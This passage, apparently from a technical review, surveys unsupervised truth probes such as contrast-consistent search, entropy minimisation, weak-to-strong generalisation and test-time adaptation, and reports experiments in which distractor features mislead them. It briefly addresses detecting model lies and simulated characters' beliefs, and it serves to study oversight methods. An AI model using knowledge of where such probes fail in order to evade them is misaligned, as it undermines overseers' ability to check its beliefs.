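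It is less clear that UnifiedQA represented the right answers when it gave wrong ones. Burns and colleagues mention in a footnote that models behaved similarly when the opening questions had correct answers, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy just by making the prompt unusual, without the model imitating any errors. The experiment shows that CCS can work when a model's outputs get worse, but it doesn't test CCS on a model that lies. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and say they knew of no existing setup for such a test.

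### A random word at the end of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised probes on prompts with a planted feature. They used Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and two 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, one of them further trained to follow instructions. Besides CCS and the principal-component probe, they tried k-means, a clustering algorithm that sorts the pair differences into two groups, each around its own center. They ran each method from 50 random starts and reported every run, not just the one with the lowest loss.

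When the movie reviews given to Chinchilla ended in "Banana" or "Shed", all three methods' accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. The principal-component probe and k-means instead separated the two words with high accuracy. CCS's results depended on the random start, and many of its probes separated the words perfectly while others failed to. When the activations were plotted along their leading directions, they formed groups by both word and sentiment, but the two word groups were further apart than the two sentiment groups.

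On a topic-classification task, however, the correct answer remained the most prominent feature in Chinchilla's activations, and the planted word came second. The principal-component probe and k-means mostly got the topics right, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the planted word. The planted word also had less effect on the instruction-trained T5. With the ordinary T5, every unsupervised method was near chance on the topics, although a probe trained with labels could classify them.

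These differences fit the view that unsupervised methods pick out whichever feature is most salient. This is true almost by definition for the principal-component probe, which finds the direction of greatest variance. The CCS results are more informative because the CCS loss also includes a consistency term, which could have prevented this but often did not.

### A character's stated opinion

Real data sets seldom have random words at the end of each text, but they often contain people's opinions. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues introduced a character called Alice, an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt included a review and Alice's randomly chosen verdict, "positive" or "negative".

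On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's verdict but not the review's sentiment. The CCS probes varied less than in the "Banana" experiment, and most random starts led to the same result. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, but it took several repetitions in the instruction-trained T5. Using a different layer of Chinchilla didn't solve the problem.

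It is tempting to conclude that the probes found what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler possibility. Each half of a contrast pair ends in "positive" or "negative", and so does Alice's verdict. The half that agrees with Alice is always the half that repeats her word:

| Alice's verdict | Text ending in "positive" | Text ending in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Agrees, same word | Disagrees, different word |
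| Negative | Disagrees, different word | Agrees, same word |

A probe that detects agreement and one that detects a repeated word give identical answers on these prompts. Prompts in which Alice expressed her opinion in other words, such as "she loved it", could have distinguished them. In either case the probe has missed the sentiment of the review, so the experiment still shows that CCS can find the wrong feature. The ambiguity matters for the stronger claim that such probes may recover the beliefs of a simulated character instead of the model's own.

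### An opinion left unstated

The next experiment avoided the repeated word. Each prompt showed Alice choosing between two topics for three short texts, then gave a fourth text without her answer. She got all three examples right in the ordinary version but got the two about companies wrong in the modified version. The modified version also included a statement that she dislikes capitalism and always answers incorrectly when the topic is a company. Half of the texts the probes had to classify were about companies.

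With the modified prompt, almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies. These probes did well on other topics, so they had not failed to learn the task. The other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the correct answer for companies. But the activations formed four clear clusters, one for each combination of the correct choice and whether the topic was a company, so a clustering method could plausibly have split them differently.

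The effect did not appear in the other two models. In the instruction-trained T5, the methods were accurate with both prompts. In the ordinary T5, CCS was only about 60% accurate on topics other than companies, even with the unmodified prompt. Farquhar and colleagues think CCS had mostly learned to tell companies from other topics.

The design also makes it hard to say which answer a truth probe should give. The last line of the prompt reports what "Alice says", so it is literally true if it gives the answer Alice would give, even when she is wrong about the topic. A probe whose output matches Alice's answers could therefore be detecting whether the text is literally true.

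In a post about the same research, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe another attempt to find a simulated person's beliefs. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. They suspected several causes, including a weak model, a bug in their code and poor generalization between data sets. They still thought the hypothesis was probably right, but were less confident than before. So there is little direct evidence that unsupervised probes recover a character's beliefs, and most of it comes from one model and one prompt.

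### The wording of the instructions

Farquhar and colleagues also changed the instructions without adding a competing feature. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. In the default prompt, they gave the model a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. In a second prompt, they first told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. In a third, they described a Professor Smith who had been given the same instructions.

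With the default prompt, the unsupervised methods did poorly on Chinchilla. Both longer prompts improved their accuracy, especially for the principal-component probe and k-means. The differences were less systematic in the other models, and most results for the ordinary T5 were near chance.

Farquhar and colleagues go too far when they argue that a method which detected knowledge would not depend on whether the prompt asks for a literal reading, because the instructions change the activations before any probe is trained. Burns and colleagues had already pointed out that CCS needs the model to actively evaluate whether the input is true, and a warning about myths might encourage it to do that. In practice, though, the researchers could tell that the longer prompts worked better only by checking against TruthfulQA's correct answers. Someone using CCS on questions without known answers could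 not make that check.

### Newer models and a wider range of methods

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published a broader set of tests on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that had not been trained to act as assistants. These models are newer than those in the earlier experiments but well behind the current frontier. The researchers tested CCS, the principal-component probe, and methods that use the model's answers.

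One of these, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, has the model label some examples, then puts those labeled examples into a new prompt as if the labels were correct. The model uses them to label more examples, and the process repeats. This method is related to the search for mutually predictable labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, but takes less compute. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, compared such simple methods with training on correct labels. Canavan and colleagues cite its finding that bootstrapping produces labels about as accurate as the search does.

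Canavan and colleagues also trained an easy-to-hard probe with correct labels on an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it unchanged to the harder data. If this probe fails in the same way as CCS, the confidence objective can't be the only cause. They tried mixed training and ensembles too, which helped only in some cases.

Their tests cover three conditions that are usually absent from standard benchmarks: a feature more salient than truth, unequal numbers of true and false examples, and questions without a factual answer.

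### A professor's opinion

Canavan and colleagues added three irrelevant features to mathematics problems: extra punctuation, a change of tense, and a character's opinion. The opinion did far more damage than the other two. Each prompt contained two solutions to a problem and a claim that the first was more correct. The version with an opinion also included a statement that a professor had given one of the two answers.

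The professor's opinion lowered accuracy both for methods that train a probe and for methods that don't. One reason may be that the models relied on the professor. This would often be sensible, since a professor's answer is usually good evidence and the models had to judge the solutions without writing out any working. If the opinion changed the model's own judgment, even a probe that recovered that judgment perfectly would become less accurate. So a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a probe switched from the model's judgment to another feature.

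The professor's number also raises a problem similar to the one with Alice's verdict. It appears in one of the two solutions, so a method could track the repeated number without representing anyone's opinion.

### Features that nobody planted

Real data often contain more than one meaningful feature. Schouten and Bloem's method, for example, found sentiment in questions about cause and effect. Canavan and colleagues used political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. The statements' labels for political leaning and correctness were uncorrelated, but every method except ensembles of principal-component probes followed leaning when the prompt asked about correctness.

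This may be partly because a statement's leaning is easier to judge than its truth. A reader can often guess the leaning from the wording, but checking the statement may require an obscure fact about a budget or a vote. If the 8-billion-parameter model hasn't learned that fact, no probe can recover it. The result would then partly reflect gaps in what the model has learned, and the methods would pick out the clearest feature left.

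Another test is harder to explain this way. It used comments from news sites, and the prompt asked either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit. A language model should be able to recognize sexually explicit text without special knowledge. Yet when the prompt asked about explicitness, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

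No method avoided the competing feature on both data sets. The ensembles that had recovered factual correctness tracked toxicity in the news comments, and bootstrapped prompting tracked political leaning in the political statements. The easy-to-hard probe failed on both, although it had learned from correct labels. Salient features can therefore mislead even a probe trained without a confidence objective, if its training data don't show which feature to ignore.

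### Why unequal numbers matter

Burns and colleagues gave CCS equal numbers of questions with each answer. Balancing the data this way requires knowing the labels, so the method had help that is easy to overlook. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) points this out and tests CCS on unbalanced data.

The problem comes from subtracting the mean activation separately for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. Suppose again that truth adds 1 along some direction and falsehood subtracts 1, and that the answer is yes for a share q of the questions. The "Yes" text is true for those questions and false for the rest, so its average value is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Subtracting this average leaves 2(1 − q) for questions whose answer is yes and −2q for the others, so truth contributes a variance of 4q(1 − q).

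| Questions whose answer is yes | Value of the "Yes" text if the answer is yes | Value if the answer is no | Variance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | none | 0 |

Imbalance moves the larger group close to the boundary at zero, where a little noise can put a question on the wrong side. If the values in the table have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the "No" texts are mirror images, a probe along the truth direction is 98% accurate on balanced data. When 90% of the answers are yes, its accuracy on that same mix falls to 69%. Changing the probe's constant b wouldn't help, because b cancels when the probe compares the two texts.

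Imbalanced data also makes the truth direction harder to find. When 90% of the questions have the same answer, truth contributes only about a third as much variance as it does on balanced data, and at 99% it contributes only a twenty-fifth. The search is then more likely to find another feature that still divides the questions evenly.

AUROC can help distinguish these problems, which accuracy alone can't do. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Moving the boundary doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change the AUROC. In the example above, a probe along the truth direction keeps an AUROC above 0.99 however unbalanced its training data were, while a probe along an unrelated direction would have an AUROC near 0.5.

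Angsten and Hays unbalanced some of the data sets that Burns and colleagues had used by removing examples with one of the labels. On movie reviews, both accuracy and AUROC fell as the imbalance grew. AUROC doesn't depend on where the decision boundary is placed, so a misplaced boundary could not fully explain the decline. The decline was smaller on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and CCS was surprisingly robust to imbalance on some data sets.

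### Training on only right or only wrong solutions

Canavan and colleagues trained CCS on mathematics solutions that were either all correct or all incorrect. It did worse with only correct solutions but not with only incorrect ones, and the same was true of the principal-component probe. The incorrect-only result conflicts with the table above, which predicts failure whenever every training example has the same label.

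A possible explanation is that the model represents blatant errors as more clearly false than subtle ones, whereas the calculation gives every falsehood the same value of −1. The activations would then still vary along the truth direction after the subtraction, and a probe could find that direction from wrong solutions alone. Correct solutions may vary less along it, which would explain the asymmetry. Canavan and colleagues did not test this, but one could check whether probes trained only on wrong solutions give the lowest scores to the most obvious mistakes.

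This success did not extend to a more realistic task, ranking safe command sequences above malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe achieved an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger Llama model. With the smaller model, it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 after training on equal numbers of safe and malicious examples.

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note that the unsupervised methods did poorly even on the balanced version. The researchers attribute this to salient features such as answer length. Unbalanced data often made the results even worse. The easy-to-hard probe avoided that further loss because it was not trained on the unbalanced examples.

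### Confidence where there is no factual answer

A confidence objective rewards definite answers to every question in the training data. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but less so for a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership, to which a good probe should give an intermediate score.

To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments, half of them typically liberal and half typically conservative in the source's classification, and used the larger Llama model. They measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from differences among the mathematics solutions:

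relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the scores on mathematics, P for the scores on political claims, and μ for the mean of each. The table gives three simple cases.

| Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 1, half at −1 | All at 0 | 100% |
| Half at 1, half at −1 | Half at 1, half at −1 | 50% |
| Close to 1, with variance 0.04 | Close to −1, with variance 0.04 | 2% |

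The top row shows the desired result. In the middle row, the method's outputs are as confident for politics as for mathematics. In the bottom row, the method has sorted the examples by subject, and its outputs barely depend on whether the solutions are correct.

Every method without correct labels for this data had a relative confidence below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. A method can therefore rank answerable questions well and still be far too confident about unanswerable ones. A probe trained with correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for every political claim did well on both measures.

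CCS tended to separate the two subjects. Subtracting a single mean from a mixed data set can create such a split, even though both halves of a contrast pair have the same subject. Suppose that, along some direction, the two halves differ by an average of 3 for mathematics and 1 for politics. If the data set contains equal numbers of each, the subtraction removes an average difference of 2. This leaves 1 for mathematics and −1 for politics, so a probe along that direction can divide the examples by subject.

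Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that the large difference between its two parts probably encouraged this failure. The result for bootstrapped prompting is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the mixture. They report that it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct, so it had also found a split within the political claims and treated it as the difference between true and false.

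## When does a rough starting classifier keep confidence training on the right variable?

CCS starts from random weights, so only its loss can guide it toward truth. In domain adaptation, training starts from a classifier that already gets many answers right. The researcher has labeled examples from one setting, the source domain, but only unlabeled inputs from the target domain, where the classifier will be used. A common approach is to train the classifier on the source labels, then minimize the entropy of its predictions on the target inputs.

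The source classifier may rely on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the source domain but not in the target domain. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei, Kumar and Ma prove that entropy minimization on target inputs can remove this reliance if the classifier starts out accurate enough. In one of their examples, biased sampling of criminal records has linked race to reoffending. Labels for an unbiased sample may be impossible to get, but unlabeled records are often available.

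### The theorem

Each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier's weighted sum is w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. In the target domain, x₁ determines the label. The spurious part x₂ follows a bell curve centered at 0 and is independent of both x₁ and the label, so the researcher wants w₂ to be zero. The algorithm's input doesn't identify which part is spurious.

In place of the entropy of a weighted sum t, the proof uses exp(−|t|), which also peaks at t = 0 and falls off exponentially on both sides. Training starts from the source classifier, and after every gradient step it rescales the weights to length 1. The theorem has three main assumptions:

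- The signal x₁ comes from a mixture of log-concave distributions. Viewed along any direction, each component has a single peak and thin tails, and its density doesn't change too abruptly.
- The components are well separated, in the sense that some classifier with w₂ = 0 has a very low loss.
- The source classifier also has a very low loss on the target inputs, w₁ has a length of at least 1/2, and the spurious part of the weighted sum varies little.

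Under these assumptions, gradient descent with small enough steps brings the length of w₂ below any chosen ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). With a finite sample, this takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ unlabeled examples, so halving ε requires about 16 times as many.

The theorem guarantees that the spurious weight disappears, but not that the remaining classifier is accurate. Chen and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simpler case, where x₁ is a single number that follows a separate bell curve for each class. If the source classifier's error on the target domain is below a certain threshold, training converges to the best possible classifier.

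### Why the spurious weight shrinks

w₂ shrinks even though nothing in the loss penalizes it directly. To see why, take the inputs for which the signal part of the weighted sum, w₁·x₁, equals μ. Since x₂ is independent of x₁, the spurious part only adds random noise to μ. The table compares the average loss without this noise and with noise of standard deviation 1.

| Signal part μ | Loss without noise | Average loss with noise |
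|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Far from the boundary, the loss curve bends upward, so noise that moves a point closer to the boundary raises the loss by more than equal noise in the other direction lowers it. Shrinking w₂ therefore reduces the loss on these points. At the boundary, noise in either direction makes the classifier more confident, so a larger w₂ reduces the loss there. If the classifier starts out accurate and confident enough, the points far from the boundary outweigh the others, and each gradient descent step shrinks w₂ and improves the classifier for the next step.

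Minimizing entropy requires a slightly more confident starting classifier than minimizing exp(−|t|) does, because the entropy curve is rounded at the top. A little noise raises the entropy only if the weighted sum is above about 1.54 or below about −1.54, which corresponds to a probability above 0.82 or below 0.18. This is why, in the earlier two-feature example, a probe near the target axis turned away from it at length 1, where the sums were close to 1 and −1, but could stay there at length 2.

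The starting classifier matters because the loss also has bad local minima. Suppose the classifier puts all its weight on x₂, so its weighted sums form a single bell curve centered on the boundary. Turning the weights slightly toward the signal lowers the loss only if it spreads the sums further. If x₂ varies more than the signal, the turn narrows the spread, so gradient descent turns the weights back toward x₂.

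### Two ways to fail

Chen and colleagues show that training can fail when their assumptions don't hold. In one example, the starting classifier ignores the signal, so μ is 0 for every input. Every input then falls in the top row of the table, and training increases the spurious weight.

The other example shows that a low initial loss isn't enough. Suppose μ is 10 or −10 for 99% of the inputs and 0 for the rest. The confident inputs have almost no loss, so they hardly affect training. Adding spurious noise with a standard deviation of 1 cuts the average loss from about 0.010 to 0.005, almost entirely by lowering the loss on the uncertain 1%. Training therefore increases w₂ even though the classifier labels nearly every input correctly. The smoothness assumption excludes such data because it requires a continuum of inputs between the very confident and the very uncertain ones.

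### What changes if the spurious feature has two values

The theorem assumes that the spurious feature follows a bell curve in the target domain. Such a feature has no gap, so when the weight vector is long enough, a classifier that relies on it alone has a higher loss than one that separates two tight groups. A researcher could then compare the losses of several training runs to see which had gone wrong.

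A two-valued feature, such as whether a prompt ends in "Banana" or "Shed", does have a gap, so choosing the run with the lower loss can select the wrong one, as it would in the two-feature example.

A good starting classifier can still keep training on the target in this case. With the loss exp(−|t|), training shrinks the weight of whichever variable, target or irrelevant, contributes less to the weighted sum. The classifier therefore ends up on the target axis only if it already sorts the points by the target when training starts, which a probe with random weights seldom does in that example.

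### Colored digits and faces

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on neural networks with colored images of handwritten digits. In the source images, the color matched the digit with probability 0.95 and was otherwise random. In the target images, it was always random. They trained a network on the source labels, then minimized entropy on the target images. They also ran a version with two classes, digits 0–4 and 5–9.

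They also trained a network to classify photographs of faces as male or female. The source photographs showed only non-blond women and blond men, while the 57,000 unlabeled target photographs had the original collection's mix of hair colors. In this test, they kept the source labels in the loss while minimizing entropy, which presumably helped keep the network near its starting point.

| Task | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
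|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81% | 88% |
| Ten digits, color matches 95% of the time | 82% | 91% |
| Two groups of digits | 94% | 96% |
| Ten digits, color matches 97% of the time | 72% | 67% |

In the last row, raising the probability of a matching color by two percentage points lowered the starting accuracy from 82% to 72%, and entropy minimization then made the network worse instead of better. A starting accuracy of 72% was too low for entropy minimization to help here, even though guessing would give only 10%. The network was 98% accurate on source images, so a researcher without target labels would have had little warning of this failure.

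Chen and colleagues also checked, with two groups of digits, whether the improvement came about the way their theory predicts. They recolored each test image 1,000 times and measured how the network's output varied with color. The theory predicts that training moves an image's average output further from the boundary, on the same side as before, and makes the output vary less with color. This happened for 93% of the 10,000 test images, but the network already classified most of those correctly. Of the 349 images that went from wrong to right, 271 fit the prediction. Another 86 images went from right to wrong.

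These are good results for a theory about linear classifiers, but the digit colors suited the theory well. The colors came from a continuous range, so they didn't divide the target images into separate groups. The digit experiments therefore don't test a spurious feature whose values have a gap between them.

### Improving the start with contrastive pretraining

If the source classifier relies too heavily on spurious features, a better representation of the inputs may help. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) tested contrastive pretraining in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*. This method, which is unrelated to the contrast pairs used in CCS, trains a network without labels to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image, such as two different crops, and different representations to different images. The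 researchers pretrained on images from both domains, trained a classifier on the source labels, and then applied self-training to the target images.

| Method | Average target accuracy on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Source labels only | 48.9% |
| Self-training | 57.0% |
| Contrastive pretraining | 62.4% |
| Contrastive pretraining, then self-training | 67.6% |

When the labeled and unlabeled images came from the same domain, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised average accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.1%.

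Garg and colleagues explain the difference with a model much like the one in Chen and colleagues' theorem. The signal is γ for one class and −γ for the other. Another d spurious coordinates match the label perfectly in the source domain but are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in the target domain. A classifier trained on the source weights the signal in proportion to γ and the spurious direction in proportion to √d. On target inputs, the signal contributes γ² to the weighted sum, while the spurious coordinates add noise with standard deviation σ√d. With γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and d = 20, the classifier is only 52% accurate on the target. Self-training from this start amplifies the spurious feature and ends near 50% accuracy, but it reaches nearly perfect accuracy when γ is at least σ.

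In this model, contrastive pretraining enlarges the signal relative to the spurious noise. A classifier trained on the new representation still uses the spurious feature, because that feature predicts the source labels, but it now starts close enough to the correct classifier for self-training to remove the remaining dependence on that feature. Without a change of domain, training on the labels doesn't lead the classifier to favor the spurious feature, so self-training has little to correct.

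Further measurements support these separate roles for contrastive pretraining and self-training. Garg and colleagues froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on their representations using target labels, to find the best accuracy each representation allowed. Contrastive pretraining raised this accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Self-training hardly changed it, but brought classifiers trained on source labels closer to it. The combination also needed target images in the pretraining. With only source images, pretraining followed by self-training did no better on average than ordinary contrastive pretraining, which includes target images, without self-training.

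Self-training can still reduce accuracy after pretraining. In simulations with deep networks, updating the whole network on its own predictions lowered accuracy by more than 10 points compared with pretraining alone, because the network overfitted to confident mistakes. Altering the images during self-training helped prevent this.

### A weak model's labels as the start

In weak-to-strong generalization, labels from a weaker model serve as the rough source classifier. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. The student may reproduce the small model's errors, but it may also do better by using what it learned in pretraining.

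To encourage the student to disagree with its supervisor, the researchers added a confidence term:

L = (1 − α)·CE(f, f_w) + α·CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's predicted probability, f̂ is that prediction rounded to 0 or 1, f_w is the supervisor's predicted probability, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier. The rounding threshold adjusts so that half the predictions in each batch round to 1, which discourages collapse but assumes balanced classes. The loss is equivalent to training the student toward the mixture (1 − α)f_w + αf̂. If the student gives 0.8, which rounds to 1, and the supervisor gives 0.3, the training target at α = 0.75 is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825.

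The largest students were trained with α = 0.75, and the others with 0.5. At 0.75, the training target always favors the class the student predicts, whatever the supervisor's label. The supervisor's label can outweigh the student's prediction only early on, because α rises from zero over the first fifth of training. Much therefore depends on what the student has learned before the confidence term dominates, just as much depends on the source classifier in domain adaptation.

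### Where the confidence loss helped

The OpenAI researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student would reach 90% with correct labels, a student at 75% has recovered half the gap. Across 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the student copy fewer of the supervisor's errors.

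With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training on the weak labels. It also helped little, or hurt performance, on some tasks where the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues also tried ordinary entropy minimization. It helped in preliminary tests with linear probes, but it was generally less effective when they trained the whole model, and it did badly when the classes were very unequal in size.

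The confidence loss largely failed when the researchers added a sentence to each prompt stating the supervisor's answer, "correct" or "incorrect". The student could then match every weak label by copying one word. On average, plain training recovered 0.2% of the gap and the confidence loss 4.6%, compared with roughly 20% and 80% on the original prompts. The added word is a two-valued feature that agrees with every training label, so neither term of the loss penalizes the student for relying on it.

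The researchers consider this case extreme but relevant, because future models may represent human judgments very clearly. In another experiment, they trained students on weak labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors. The students did much better than their supervisor when the errors were random, but when the errors were easy for them to predict, they learned the errors and improved little.

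### Later tests

The confidence loss has had mixed results since then. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the language model Qwen-14B on labels from two weaker models. The table shows the accuracy of the supervisor, and of the student after each type of training.

| Supervisor | Data set | Supervisor | Plain training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
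| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its GPT-2 supervisor. The supervisor's accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The loss helped on BoolQ with the better supervisor, which fits the theory that confidence training needs a decent start, but it also worked well with GPT-2 on SciQ, a set of science questions where GPT-2 was no more accurate. Plain training had already taken the student to 78% on SciQ but only 66% on BoolQ, so on BoolQ the student probably had many more wrong guesses for the confidence loss to reinforce. Lang and colleagues did not measure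 whether those guesses copied GPT-2's errors or were the student's own.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for a student that learns from several weak supervisors. Only the part of the supervisors' errors that the student can learn affects the student, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one.

The loss has also done less well when the supervisor learned from a different kind of data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the loss raised accuracy from 66.8% to 68.3% on ordinary photographs without such a shift. On satellite images from a different period, it lowered accuracy from 25.7% to 24.8%, compared with the supervisor's 26.2%. The loss did slightly worse than plain training in six of their seven text comparisons, two of which involved no shift. *Trust Functions*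 (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong weak labels can completely destabilize a student's training under such a shift.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reduced the weight of the confidence term, α, to 0.2 because the term was unstable with small batches, and found a slight improvement. This lower weight leaves the student much less free to disagree with its supervisor, whether the student is right or wrong.

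*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied supervisors that had learned a spurious feature, such as the background in photographs of birds, and varied the share of unlabeled images in which that feature pointed to the wrong class. The student's advantage over its supervisor shrank as the mix became more balanced, probably because the supervisor had labeled all the images in advance, so a balanced set contained more of its systematic errors. Chen and colleagues' method does rely on target data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, but its labels change as the classifier improves.

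Liu and colleagues then retrained each student on the images it was most confident about, still using the supervisor's labels but with a loss that tolerates some wrong labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the unlabeled set was balanced, the selection worked partly by discarding images in which the spurious feature pointed to the wrong class, which removed many of the supervisor's likely errors.

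## How does confidence training fail on new image data?

People who use an image classifier often have the trained network but not its labeled training photographs, perhaps because the developer kept them private. If their own photographs are foggy or grainy, they can improve the network only with those unlabeled photographs and the network's predictions. Researchers call this test-time adaptation.

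### Tent and its early gains

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, were the first to adapt a network in this way with entropy as the only loss. Their method changes only the network's normalization layers. These layers take each channel of the activations (the values of one feature across an image), subtract a mean μ, divide by a standard deviation σ, and then apply a scale γ and a shift β:

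x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Tent discards the values of μ and σ from training and computes new ones from each batch of test images. It then adjusts the scales γ and shifts β by gradient descent on the average entropy of the predictions. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Everything else stays fixed, including the final layer that turns activations into class scores.

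Wang and colleagues noted that a model can trivially minimize the entropy of a single prediction by putting all the probability on the class that is already most likely. They relied on the shared scales and shifts to prevent this, since every update affects all the images in a batch, but sharing them doesn't rule out collapse.

Tent's early results were very good. On ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog, its error rate was 44.0%, compared with 50.2% for the best single method of robust training, which required changing how the network was originally trained. The table gives error rates for two smaller collections at the highest level of corruption.

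| Images | No adaptation | New μ and σ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the new means and standard deviations, which involve no confidence objective. Entropy minimization accounted for 3 of the 26.5 points gained on CIFAR-10-C and about 5 of the 30 on CIFAR-100-C.

Wang and colleagues also reported failures. When they adapted a classifier of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%, which fits the theory that confidence training needs a classifier that is already reasonably accurate. Updating all the parameters instead of only the scales and shifts never improved on the original network. Tent also didn't help on test sets that other researchers had made by repeating the original data collection, where the change in the data was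 natural and harder to describe.

### Tighter clusters that drift away

Wang and colleagues chose entropy partly because a network's more confident predictions are more often right, which suggested that those predictions could replace labels. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this on ImageNet photographs with a moderate amount of noise. They left out of the adaptation data every image the network already classified correctly, 45% of the total. Tent still raised accuracy on a separate set of images by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when it adapted to all the images. Even when they left out every image whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

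A network can improve by becoming more confident in answers that are all wrong. Press and colleagues attribute this to changes in the embeddings, the activations just before the final layer. Entropy minimization pulls the embeddings of similar images together, and because all images share the same scales and shifts, images outside the adaptation data also become more tightly grouped.

They tracked this process for 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted images, using two measures. The silhouette score is high when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the others. Their "shift distance" is the average distance between each cluster's center and where clean images of the matching class lie.

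Accuracy first rose and then fell, while the silhouette score increased in both phases in more than 98% of cases. In the first phase, larger increases in the score were associated with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70), and the shift distance changed little. In the second phase, the clusters moved away from the original classes, and the further they moved, the more accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.79). The final layer doesn't change, so it still divides the space according to where the classes used to be.

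These are correlations, so the drift could be a cause of the errors or a symptom of some other problem. Still, they show that tight clusters and confident predictions are not evidence that adaptation is still helping. The shift distance distinguishes the two phases, but computing it requires labeled images like the original ones, which are usually unavailable in this setting.

In *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) adapted a network to the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C in turn, repeating the sequence 50 times without resetting the network. Its error rate was 18.3% without adaptation. Tent lowered the error rate to 12.6% after one round, but it had risen to 45.8% by the fiftieth. By then, the network's confidence poorly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58.

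The decline was much worse when Lee and colleagues added images that belonged to none of the ten classes. Entropy minimization rewards a definite answer for these images too, although every answer is wrong. The error rate rose from 27.8% after one round to 85.2% after 50, close to the 90% that a network would get by always giving the same answer.

### Confident because of the background

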